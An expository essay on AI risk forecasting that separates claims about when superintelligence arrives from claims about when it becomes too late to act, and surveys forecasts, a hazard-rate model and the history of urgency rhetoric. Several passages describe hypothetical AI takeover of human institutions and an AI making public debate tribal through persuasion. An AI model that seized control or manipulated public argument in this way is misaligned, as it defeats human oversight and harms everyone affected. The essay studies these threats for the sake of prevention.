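# The "crunchtime" claim about AI: a forecast of when dangerous AI arrives, or of when it becomes too late to act

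## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

In writing about the dangers of AI, "crunch time" means a short period when decisions about AI matter unusually much. Writers differ about how long it lasts and why it matters. In November 2026 several AI safety researchers put its length at about a year or less and called on companies and governments to halt or sharply slow development of the most advanced AI systems within that time.

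Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology who blogs about AI risk, was one of the people making this call. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, a newsletter post of 11 November, Häggström (2026) warned of "very deep trouble unless we pull the emergency brakes pretty much immediately". He was responding to a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He also collected reactions to the report. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had written that the finding, taken at face value, "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had just brought its forecast dates forward. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood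 Research, put the chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

Häggström had launched his newsletter a year earlier, on 7 November 2025, under the name *Crunch Time for Humanity*. His opening post, *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, already said "Crunch time is now." He had a longer period in mind, though, and wrote of "timelines measured in years, not decades" and of an "extremely rough ride" over "the next five or ten years". A few days later, *Crunch Time for Humanity* (Häggström, 2025), a notice on his older, mostly Swedish blog, explained how he had come to this view. He had thought the great change was at least decades away, but his estimates began to shrink around 2019, and meeting Kokotajlo in early 2023 persuaded him to take seriously the possibility that it was only years away.

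Many forecasts were longer then. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median in the month of the launch as around 2030, meaning he thought the true date was equally likely to be earlier or later than that. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

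The demand stayed much the same as the forecasts changed. In May 2026 Häggström, in *The situation we are in*, endorsed a warning from METR's founder, Beth Barnes, that AI capable of causing human extinction might come "quite possibly within the next few years". He asked for legislation and binding international agreements, and added, "We have no time to waste." On 6 November the Norwegian newspaper Morgenbladet ran a six-page profile of him with "We must brake" in the headline (Häggström 2026, *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*). METR had published its report only the day before, so he had probably not read it when he gave the interview.

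This history exposes an ambiguity. The forecasts that Häggström quotes on 11 November are about when companies will have built a certain kind of AI, while his demand is about how long it will remain possible to stop them. The demand follows from the forecasts only with further premises. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is a strong reason to stop at once if stopping takes months to arrange, or if it becomes impossible after a certain stage. If a government could stop the companies in an afternoon, even just before superintelligence, the same forecast would leave some room to wait for better evidence. Conversely, someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 may still want to stop the companies this year, for instance because they will be richer and harder to restrain later.

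Six days later Häggström passed on an argument of this other kind. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he was coming to think enormous changes might happen "within months rather than years". He also reported the views of Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, who thinks an AI takeover is plausible within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also worries that a foreign rival could steal the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because the leading companies guard their systems poorly. After a theft, a company could no longer halt its technology everywhere by stopping its own work. When that point comes depends on spies and computer security as well as on how fast AI improves.

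### Superintelligence and the default timeline

Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at almost everything, though definitions vary. Shlegeris, in the statement that Häggström quotes, describes AI "much smarter than humans in every way". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, requires that the AI substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Requiring "all" affects the forecast date, because an AI that outdoes every mathematician and programmer but cannot run a factory would meet a loose definition but not a strict one, and the two could be met weeks or years apart.

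Some forecasters avoid the problem by naming narrower milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's post of 10 November. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters think the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027, and give the top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

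AI research gets special attention because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress speeds itself up. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Its definition covers both an AI that rewrites its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

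People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, written in November, Conitzer (2026) calls it plausible with today's AI abilities and says companies are starting to pursue it. Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. They may not differ much about the facts, since the term covers both a mild form, in which AI helps people build the next model, and the full form, in which AI builds it without them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the November forecasts, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that no single moment marks the start. He still finds it useful to speak of a point where the process has clearly begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved and each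 advance bringing on the next one faster.

A default timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive if nobody deliberately slows development. That condition is easy to leave out when repeating a forecast. Lifland and his colleagues give their date for the superhuman researcher "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they urge the industry to slow down, so they are in effect forecasting what happens if people ignore their advice. If companies paused in the spring of 2027 and no such AI appeared that year, that would not make the forecast wrong. A person can also have a short default timeline but predict that the capability will actually arrive much later, if they expect efforts to slow development to succeed.

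### Takeover, pause and pacing

Takeover means AI systems seizing control from human institutions. Shlegeris also counts cases where they destroy institutions such as governments instead of running them. He expects superintelligent AI to take over because developers do not seem to know how to give AI human values. He sees a serious chance that all or most people would then die, either at once or within a few years. Superintelligence, takeover and extinction are separate steps in his account, so a listener can accept one without accepting the next.

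"Braking" means either a pause, which stops frontier AI development for a time, or pacing, which deliberately limits its speed. Amodei gave no exact number for the limit, but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies take adequate time to safeguard their models and align them (get them to pursue what their developers intend), and that outside evaluators working inside each company confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states.

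Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to pause AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland argues that research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. They differ because they disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, more than the American lead over China allows, so he thinks an international agreement is probably unavoidable.

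### Window, lead time and point of no return

A window is the period in which a particular action can still achieve its aim. Each action has its own window because different actions stop being effective at different times. A company can decide on its own to let evaluators in, whereas a treaty requires other governments to want it and a way to check that they comply.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, written two days after Häggström's post, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) puts his median date for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions" at perhaps early 2028. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to align its AI in time, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months, or between May and November 2027. This window for action closes before his median date for arrival. He derives the deadline from the forecast,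 so most of his reason for it would disappear if superintelligence turned out to be ten years away. Christiano's worry about theft is less closely tied to the forecast, since a rival could steal the weights during a year in which AI hardly improved.

Lead time is the interval between deciding on an action and its taking effect. The longer it is, the earlier people must decide. Suppose a treaty must be in force three years from now and takes two years to negotiate and ratify. Governments then have one year to start, so "act within a year" is true even if nobody expects superintelligence that soon. Jurkovic complains that most people in non-technical AI safety work are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off in 6 to 12 months. He wants them to press the companies directly or lobby California's government, because those routes are faster.

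"Crunch time" can mean that the emergency has started or that it is time to prepare for it. In an interview that Wilbin summarised for the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra used it for a future stage when AI starts to automate AI research and companies could redirect much of that AI labour from making further progress to protecting people. In her view, work with inherently long lead times should be done before then. Häggström considered crunch time to have begun by November 2025.

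The point of no return is the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that this is the date that matters. He defined it a little more narrowly, as the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. That day could come while governments still have plenty of power, if nobody can persuade them to use it. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. Kokotajlo considers the point of no return already passed in this case, even though the AI might need years to conquer anything.

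He added that influence might decline over several years instead of disappearing in a day, and that the decline might already have begun. If the chance of changing course falls from 60% to 50% to 40%, no single day is clearly the point of no return, and two people who agree on all of those numbers could still choose different dates for it.

### Six different "times until"

Mowshowitz noticed in November that people comparing their timelines were often measuring different things. He listed six:

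1. the time until someone develops an AI system with particular capabilities;
2. the time until AI has some given impact in the physical world;
3. the time until the point of no return;
4. the time until AI has taken over AI research and humans are functionally out of the loop;
5. the time until visible takeover, with AIs clearly in charge;
6. the time until every one of us is physically dead.

One person can consistently give different dates for when it becomes too late to act and when disaster comes. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025. In its main storyline, as Häggström recounts, humans irreversibly lose control in late 2027 and die out in 2030. Either date could be given as the date of the disaster, but the earlier one is what matters to someone deciding when to act.

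Mowshowitz's odds for 2027 also vary with the event being forecast. He gives a superhuman AI researcher somewhat less than an even chance of arriving that year. He calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity will pass the full point of no return that year, or in effect lose control of the future.

Some of the gaps between dates are delays, because a capable AI still needs time to design things and people or machines need time to build them. Other gaps depend on choices. A company might keep its researchers even though it owns an AI that could replace them, or it might hand the work over before the AI is quite good enough. Some of the events may also never happen. For example, someone who expects developers to solve alignment might forecast a date for superintelligence without expecting a takeover at all.

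The six also don't have to come in a fixed order. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but it has made public argument so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. In that case, the point of no return comes before any superhuman AI researcher exists. With good safeguards and a working off switch, the point of no return could come long after such a researcher exists, or not at all.

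Some people who work on AI safety say that decisive action must come within about a year. They could mean that superintelligence will probably arrive that soon if nobody slows down, or that the means of preventing a disaster will disappear that soon, whenever superintelligence arrives. Which do they mean, and how strong is the case for each claim as of December 2026?

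## Five things "act within a year" can mean

Imminent arrival and a closing window are the two most common reasons for saying that people must act within a year. There are at least three others, so the same demand can rest on any of these claims:

1. **Arrival:** if nobody deliberately slows development, superintelligence will probably exist within a year.
2. **Window:** a particular action that could work today will no longer work a year from now.
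3. **Lead time:** the danger is further off, but the action takes so long that people must start it this year.
4. **Small chance:** superintelligence probably won't arrive within a year, but the stakes are high enough to justify acting on the chance that it will.
5. **Early work:** work done this year will achieve much more than the same work done later.

A person can hold several of these claims at once. Häggström reports that Christiano fears both an early takeover and a theft that would make AI harder to stop. But the claims can be wrong for different reasons, so someone who gives up one may still have good grounds for demanding action within a year.

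### Arrival within the year

If "probably" means a chance above 50%, few of the researchers who raised the alarm in November 2026 made the arrival claim. In a statement that Häggström quotes, Shlegeris gave superintelligence about one chance in three of arriving within a year and called it more likely than not within three years. Jurkovic's median was early 2028. The AI Futures Project came closest, but the milestone it thought likely in 2027 required an AI to be superhuman only at research. For AI better than top experts at virtually everything, its range ran from below 50% to above it.

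So "superintelligence is a year away" overstates what most of them believe. A one-in-three chance is still very large for something that might kill everyone, but a person can act on that risk without expecting the event to happen.

The arrival claim is false if companies develop AI at full speed for a year and nobody builds superintelligence. This makes it the easiest of the five to check, at least for a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance. A year without superintelligence is only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a one-in-three chance, because they already thought it probably wouldn't arrive. If companies slow down, the year doesn't test the claim.

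### A closing window

"Soon it will be too late" is incomplete until someone specifies what it will be too late to do. The claim is then false if people can still do it successfully after the deadline, or if it could never have worked, since acting earlier would not have helped either. Neither test depends on whether superintelligence is one year away or twenty.

The best-known argument for tracking how long we can still act, rather than when AI arrives, is Kokotajlo's 2020 post on the point of no return. He wrote it because people planning their careers kept asking when AI would take over, since a plan that only produces results afterwards is useless. He argued that they were asking about the wrong date, because it might be too late to act years before the usual milestones, such as the deployment of superhuman AI or the world economy doubling in four years.

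In one of Kokotajlo's examples, which doesn't require superhuman AI, weak, specialised AI systems spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. By the time people see the danger, AI is making so much money that they can't overcome the political opposition to slowing down. They wish they had built a political movement earlier, when it would have faced less opposition. He also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who drew a comparison with climate change. The effects of emissions come so late that the chance to prevent them can be gone long before the worst damage occurs. Ord advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it".

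This is close to true by definition, because a person who wants to change an outcome has to act while they still can. It is hard to apply, though, because nobody can recognize a point of no return as it passes, and political options in particular often come back. In Kokotajlo's example, the opposition to slowing down might look unbeatable one year and collapse the next, after a bad accident. Someone who says a window will close for good therefore has to explain why it won't reopen, as well as why it will close.

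The same form of argument can support the opposite action. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argued that humanity should build superintelligence now because it may not get another chance. wolajacy attributes AI progress to computing, which gets steadily cheaper over the long run, and investment, which grows quickly in the short run but depends on the mood of the markets. In wolajacy's view, a pause would interrupt the growth in investment and probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Restarting would be difficult, and wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

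Here the window is for building, whereas Kokotajlo's was for preventing a disaster. If a pause would lead to a long slump, it would also give people far more time to prevent a disaster than its supporters usually hope for. People who agreed with wolajacy about the markets could want the pause for that reason.

### Long lead times

The lead-time claim combines an estimate of how long an action takes with an estimate of when its result is needed. It is false if there is a faster way to get the same result, or if the result isn't needed until later.

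Some actions take years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle very rapid AI progress, describes two as feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. These are making agreements to share power once AI has matched human abilities, and improving slow-moving institutions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds outreach to high-school students and support for candidates for state or junior national office, who need time to rise to more influential positions.

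None of these would be much use if superintelligence were a year away. The lead-time claim holds only if the danger is far enough off for the action to finish in time but close enough that starting next year would be too late. So although people who believe either claim would say there is no time to lose, those who believe the arrival claim should usually drop slow plans, while those who believe the lead-time claim should start them at once.

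Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, estimates how much an uncertain arrival date reduces the value of a slow project, using a book as the example. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to take it up. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within those five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. After publishing *The Precipice*, he thought there was no time for another book, which he now considers a mistake. He guesses that if a person's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, about half the time it will still be their best option after they allow for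 AI.

That conclusion depends heavily on Shlegeris's forecast. If his one-in-three chance applied every year, the chance of getting five clear years would be two-thirds to the fifth power, or about 13%, and the same book would lose 87% of its value.

### A small chance of something terrible

In March 2022, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, was decades away according to most forecasts. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, Colbourn (2022) noted that most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, emphasised median dates between 2050 and 2060. He argued that they should instead treat the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 10% as the deadline for making it safe. He also proposed defining crunch time as any time when there is at least a 10% chance of AGI within ten years.

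Aiming to be ready by the median date is a terrible plan if being late could mean extinction, because even a person with a perfect forecast would be too late half the time. Colbourn adapted an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, arguing that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more to prepare than it was doing about AI.

Commenters disputed Colbourn's numbers. He had written of an "increasingly broad consensus" for a 10% chance within ten years, relying partly on Holden Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% within fourteen years. Stefan Schubert replied that Karnofsky's estimate was one person's view and covered a longer period. Another commenter cited a figure of around 8% by 2032 from a 2019 survey. Colbourn answered that Karnofsky's estimate might come to 6 or 7% over ten years, and that the difference wouldn't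 change his actions much. That is reasonable, but it also means that 10% was a round number, and there was no special reason to put the deadline there instead of at 6%.

Rohin Shah rejected Colbourn's statement that most people working on alignment thought AGI would probably lead to doom. Colbourn changed the figure to 30%, the median answer in a survey of people working on AI risk. A 10% chance of AGI and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives would make a 3% chance of catastrophe, though Colbourn suspected the 30% should be higher for AGI that came so early.

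*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026), an update published in January 2026, moved the year by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving to 2026 itself. The goal to meet by the deadline was now a global treaty banning superintelligence. He based the new year on a page that combines public forecasts. Its 80% range for the arrival of AGI began in 2027, which left about a 10% chance that AGI would come sooner.

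A commenter called fergusq objected that those forecasts were about something much less dangerous. One of them, on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked when a single AI system would do four things:

- pass a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the AI from a person;
- do well on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
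- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

An AI might do all four tasks and still be unable to threaten anybody. Colbourn replied that a single system with such varied abilities would be general enough to do AI research too, and so would soon lead to superintelligence. He added that step to his post. fergusq answered that a company could train one network on the four tasks. Colbourn agreed but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this. He said the ability most relevant to the risk would be matching the top companies' staff at AI research, but that by the time anyone could settle a forecast about it, the world might have passed the point of no return. fergusq still recommended forecasting automated AI research directly.

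fergusq has the better of this exchange. A 10% chance of one event can't set the deadline for preparing for a different one, unless there is also an estimate of how often and how quickly the first leads to the second. Colbourn's extra step may be right, but it has its own probability, and that has to go into the calculation.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, put the chance of AGI in 2026 below 10%, and the chance of doom if it did arrive then also below 10%, which makes the chance of both less than 1%. He still considered AI risk "among the most important things to work on", so he and Colbourn disagreed more about whether the risk was an emergency than about whether it deserved attention.

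The 10% rule also sets one threshold for every action, though the right threshold depends on the action's benefits and drawbacks. A government could justify a cheap emergency plan at a chance of one in a thousand, but a worldwide ban on a technology needs a stronger case. The rule gives a date to finish by, so anyone who uses it still has to subtract the lead time to find when to start. The deadline can also keep moving. If the chance of AGI stayed at 5% a year, the 10% date would remain about two years away for as long as AGI hadn't arrived.

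Other writers have made the argument with smaller numbers. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from "at least a 1% chance" of superintelligence within five years and adds that humanity can't be confident of surviving long afterwards. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the starting probability for any one of them should be very small. That would be reasonable if we knew nothing specific about this decade. People who forecast early arrival think recent progress in AI sets this decade apart, so the disagreement is about the evidence for that.

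A different objection is that the numbers may be worthless. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a probability can be no more than a guess and carries no authority by itself. Policymakers who act on one must be able to justify it to the public, because legitimate government requires this. The objection is stronger against a ban, which restricts people who may not share the forecast, than against a researcher's choice to work on AI safety, which restricts nobody.

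Ord takes seriously a small chance that transformative AI will arrive within a year, but he doesn't conclude that everyone should prepare only for that. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. In August 2026 he told the interviewer Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months, though he thought that less likely. In *Broad timelines* he compared the situation to a mayor's on hearing that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as usual just because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. Ord wants governments and academics to do more to hedge against early arrival, and he suspects that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. Mowshowitz, whose forecast is shorter, said much the same in November. He argued that a plan is bad if it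 needs more time than 2027 may allow, and also if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

A year without dangerous AI is almost no evidence against the small-chance claim. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the chance is negligible, that the proposed action wouldn't reduce the danger, or that the action would do more harm than it prevents.

### Work that is worth more early

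The early-work claim is that work done this year achieves more than the same work would next year. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave reasons to expect earlier work to be more valuable, and other reasons to expect it to be less valuable.

Ord's reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that other people would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

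Ord also had reasons for starting early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it comes, and earlier training leaves more years to use the skills. An hour spent bringing people into a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, just as a skyscraper's builders must finish one storey before starting the next, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last effect, and noted that the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

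His advice was to build up people, money and influence first and leave most of the specific research for later. He assumed 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If there is only one year, the same reasoning leads to nearly the opposite advice, which is to focus on the specific research, because a movement has little time to grow and the danger is close enough for researchers to see what they are dealing with.

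A year after Ord's essay, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, set out why people might put too little work into early scenarios even if those scenarios are unlikely. If AI comes late, many people will have had decades to make it safe, and one more researcher will add little. If it comes soon, only the people already available can help, so each of them counts for more. He compared the value of extra work on "soon" (the next 20 years) with "later" (the 50 years after that), using three ratios:

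value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

The last ratio comes from an assumption that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra researcher adds less as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

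Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work in future and that both fields keep growing exponentially. Under this assumption, work on the later scenario was about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models, and concluded that the two kinds of work were similarly valuable, with a weak case for doing more on early scenarios.

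The case is weak partly because the estimates varied so much. In the first model, taking the lowest answer to each question gives a ratio of about 0.12, and the highest gives about 150. Most of the ratios were based on only five estimates. Cotton-Barratt also saw a danger in overconfidence about early arrival. If the threat didn't come on schedule, those who had warned of it might look silly, which could make it harder to draw attention to the more likely case of AI arriving later.

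More recent work suggests that the answer depends on what a person has to offer, so "this year matters most" could be true for a researcher but not for a donor. Forethought compared scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, by 2035 and by 2045 to see where extra effort would do the most good. For preventing AI takeover, it favoured scenarios 2 to 10 years away. Researchers who could start immediately had the most effect at the short end of that range and donors at the long end, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well until there are enough people and projects to use the money. Forethought favoured scenarios more than ten years away for improving the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

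Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now rather than waiting. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, who put the chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years at perhaps 25%, argued that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If that is right, even people who don't expect early arrival have reason to prepare for it.

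### Two rates that add up

A simple model shows why the arrival claim and the window claim are so easy to confuse. Suppose that people begin an action *t* years from now and that it takes *L* years to have its effect. Its chance of working is

*s* · exp(−(λ + μ)(*t* + *L*))

Here the arrival rate, λ, is the yearly hazard that superintelligence arrives, and the loss rate, μ, is the yearly hazard that the action becomes impossible for some other reason. The chance that the action works if neither happens before it takes effect is *s*. The chance that superintelligence hasn't arrived by then is exp(−λ(*t* + *L*)), and the chance that the action hasn't become impossible for another reason is exp(−μ(*t* + *L*)). If the two events are independent, the chance that neither has happened is the product, exp(−(λ + μ)(*t* + *L*)).

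Each year of delay multiplies the chance of success by exp(−(λ + μ)), which depends only on the sum of the rates. Compare two people who disagree completely about why time is short:

| | Expects early arrival | Expects to lose the option |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate λ | 0.405 | 0.05 |
| Loss rate μ | 0 | 0.355 |
| Chance that superintelligence arrives within the year | 33% | 5% |
| Chance that the option disappears for another reason within the year | 0% | 30% |
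| Share of the chance of success lost by waiting a year | 33% | 33% |

The first person's forecast matches Shlegeris's one in three. The second thinks superintelligence is very unlikely this year but worries about something like theft or a political change. Both lose a third of their chance of success by waiting a year, so both could sign the same open letter, and readers couldn't tell from their urgency which of them expects superintelligence.

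The two people should still want different things done. Suppose the second person could halve the arrival rate by getting companies to slow down. A year's delay would then eliminate 32% of the chance of success, rather than 33%. Halving the loss rate instead, perhaps through better security, would lower that figure to 20%. For the first person, halving the arrival rate would lower it to 18%, and protecting the option would have no effect.

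The model's constant rates are a major simplification. In Cotra's extrapolation, which Häggström quotes, the pace of AI progress doubles within six months, then again within three months, then within six weeks. If anything like that happened, the arrival rate would climb steeply.

With constant rates, the formula also fails to capture the lead-time claim. A long lead time lowers the chance of success, but a year's delay removes the same share of that chance however long the action takes. The share does depend on lead time if the danger is concentrated in later years. Suppose the combined rate is 0.05 a year for three years and 0.5 a year after that. For an action that takes effect immediately, waiting a year removes about 5% of the chance of success. For one that takes three years, the same wait removes 39%, because the action then takes effect a year into the more dangerous period.

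The two rates also aren't independent. A theft of model weights, for example, would make the technology harder to stop and bring the thief closer to building superintelligence. Adding the rates counts such an event twice, which makes waiting look worse than it is. In the model, a lost option never returns, although political options sometimes do, and an option can disappear while the action is under way. The second assumption fits a treaty that can collapse during negotiations better than a book that is already at the printer.

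Finally, some actions work better later, as Ord's point about nearsightedness suggests. If *s* grows over time, waiting is better whenever *s* grows faster than λ and μ together reduce the chance of success. At a combined rate of 0.405, *s* would have to grow by about 50% a year, while at 0.05 a little over 5% would be enough. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If *s* grew that fast, waiting would be justified at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Even that assumes a lot of growth in *s*, because each extra person tends to add less than the last.

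## How the language of urgency has been used since 2015

In 2015 most people who worried about advanced AI thought they had decades, and they asked for research rather than a halt. That January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The programme, published in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had one session on how and when someone might create human-level AI, and another called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports that AI researchers polled at the conference gave a median date of 2045 for human-level AI, and that some guessed hundreds of years or more.

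An open letter followed, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". It was timely because AI had begun to make money. Once a technique was good enough to sell, even a small improvement was worth a great deal, which drew in more investment. The letter gave no year for any milestone, which probably made it easier to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), signed it, as did Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whom the AI researcher Andrew Ng counted among the critics of "hype" about superintelligence. People who disagreed about the date by centuries could still agree that research should begin. Of the five claims, the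 letter's is closest to the early-work claim.

In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the document attached to the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) also argued that the probability of building AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify "a modest investment" in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. This was a much smaller request than the halt that Häggström and others demanded in 2026.

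The institute's page on myths also argues that some safety problems may take decades to solve, so it would be unwise to leave them until just before the AI is switched on. Reporters still wrote about killer robots. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, which put attendance in San Juan at roughly 70, complained that such coverage turned the technology into "a carnival sideshow".

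The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the phrase "crunch time" as the title of the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, which Grace (2015) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 29*. Bostrom advised working first on problems whose answers are worth much more if they come early, such as AI safety. Most questions in mathematics can wait, because an earlier answer gains little and later people or machines will be better at finding it. He also recommended working out which considerations matter most and building up a group of capable people who could respond to new information. This too is an early-work claim, though he set a darker tone by comparing humanity to children holding the triggers of a bomb.

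Grace quoted an opposing view from Ng, who said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. One of Grace's readers objected that overpopulation on Mars would be obvious when it came, but the moment when safety research became possible might not be, and it might come too late. The reader suggested that researchers who thought it was too early should say when they would start, for example when an AI passed a particular test.

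### The missing alarm and OpenAI's trigger

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people would never agree such a moment had come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people hesitate more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected many signs of AGI but nothing that would work like a fire alarm, because people could always dispute what a given sign meant. For instance,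 when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess didn't require general intelligence.

He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. When people can't see how to do something, it feels just as far off whether it is fifty years away or two. The date of AGI also depends on what the best-informed people know, so almost everyone else will be less able to predict it than Wright and Fermi were to predict their own breakthroughs.

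Yudkowsky chose those two cases, and forecasters have also erred in the other direction, as with the Future of Life Institute's examples of fusion power plants and flying cars. Together the examples support his claim that experts are bad at dating breakthroughs, but they give no reason to think that the one in AI is close.

Yudkowsky had a test for people who were sure that AGI was far off. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that it was, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named getting a high score on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences. He thought that anyone who could really rule things out for ten years should already have had a list of things AI couldn't do within two years.

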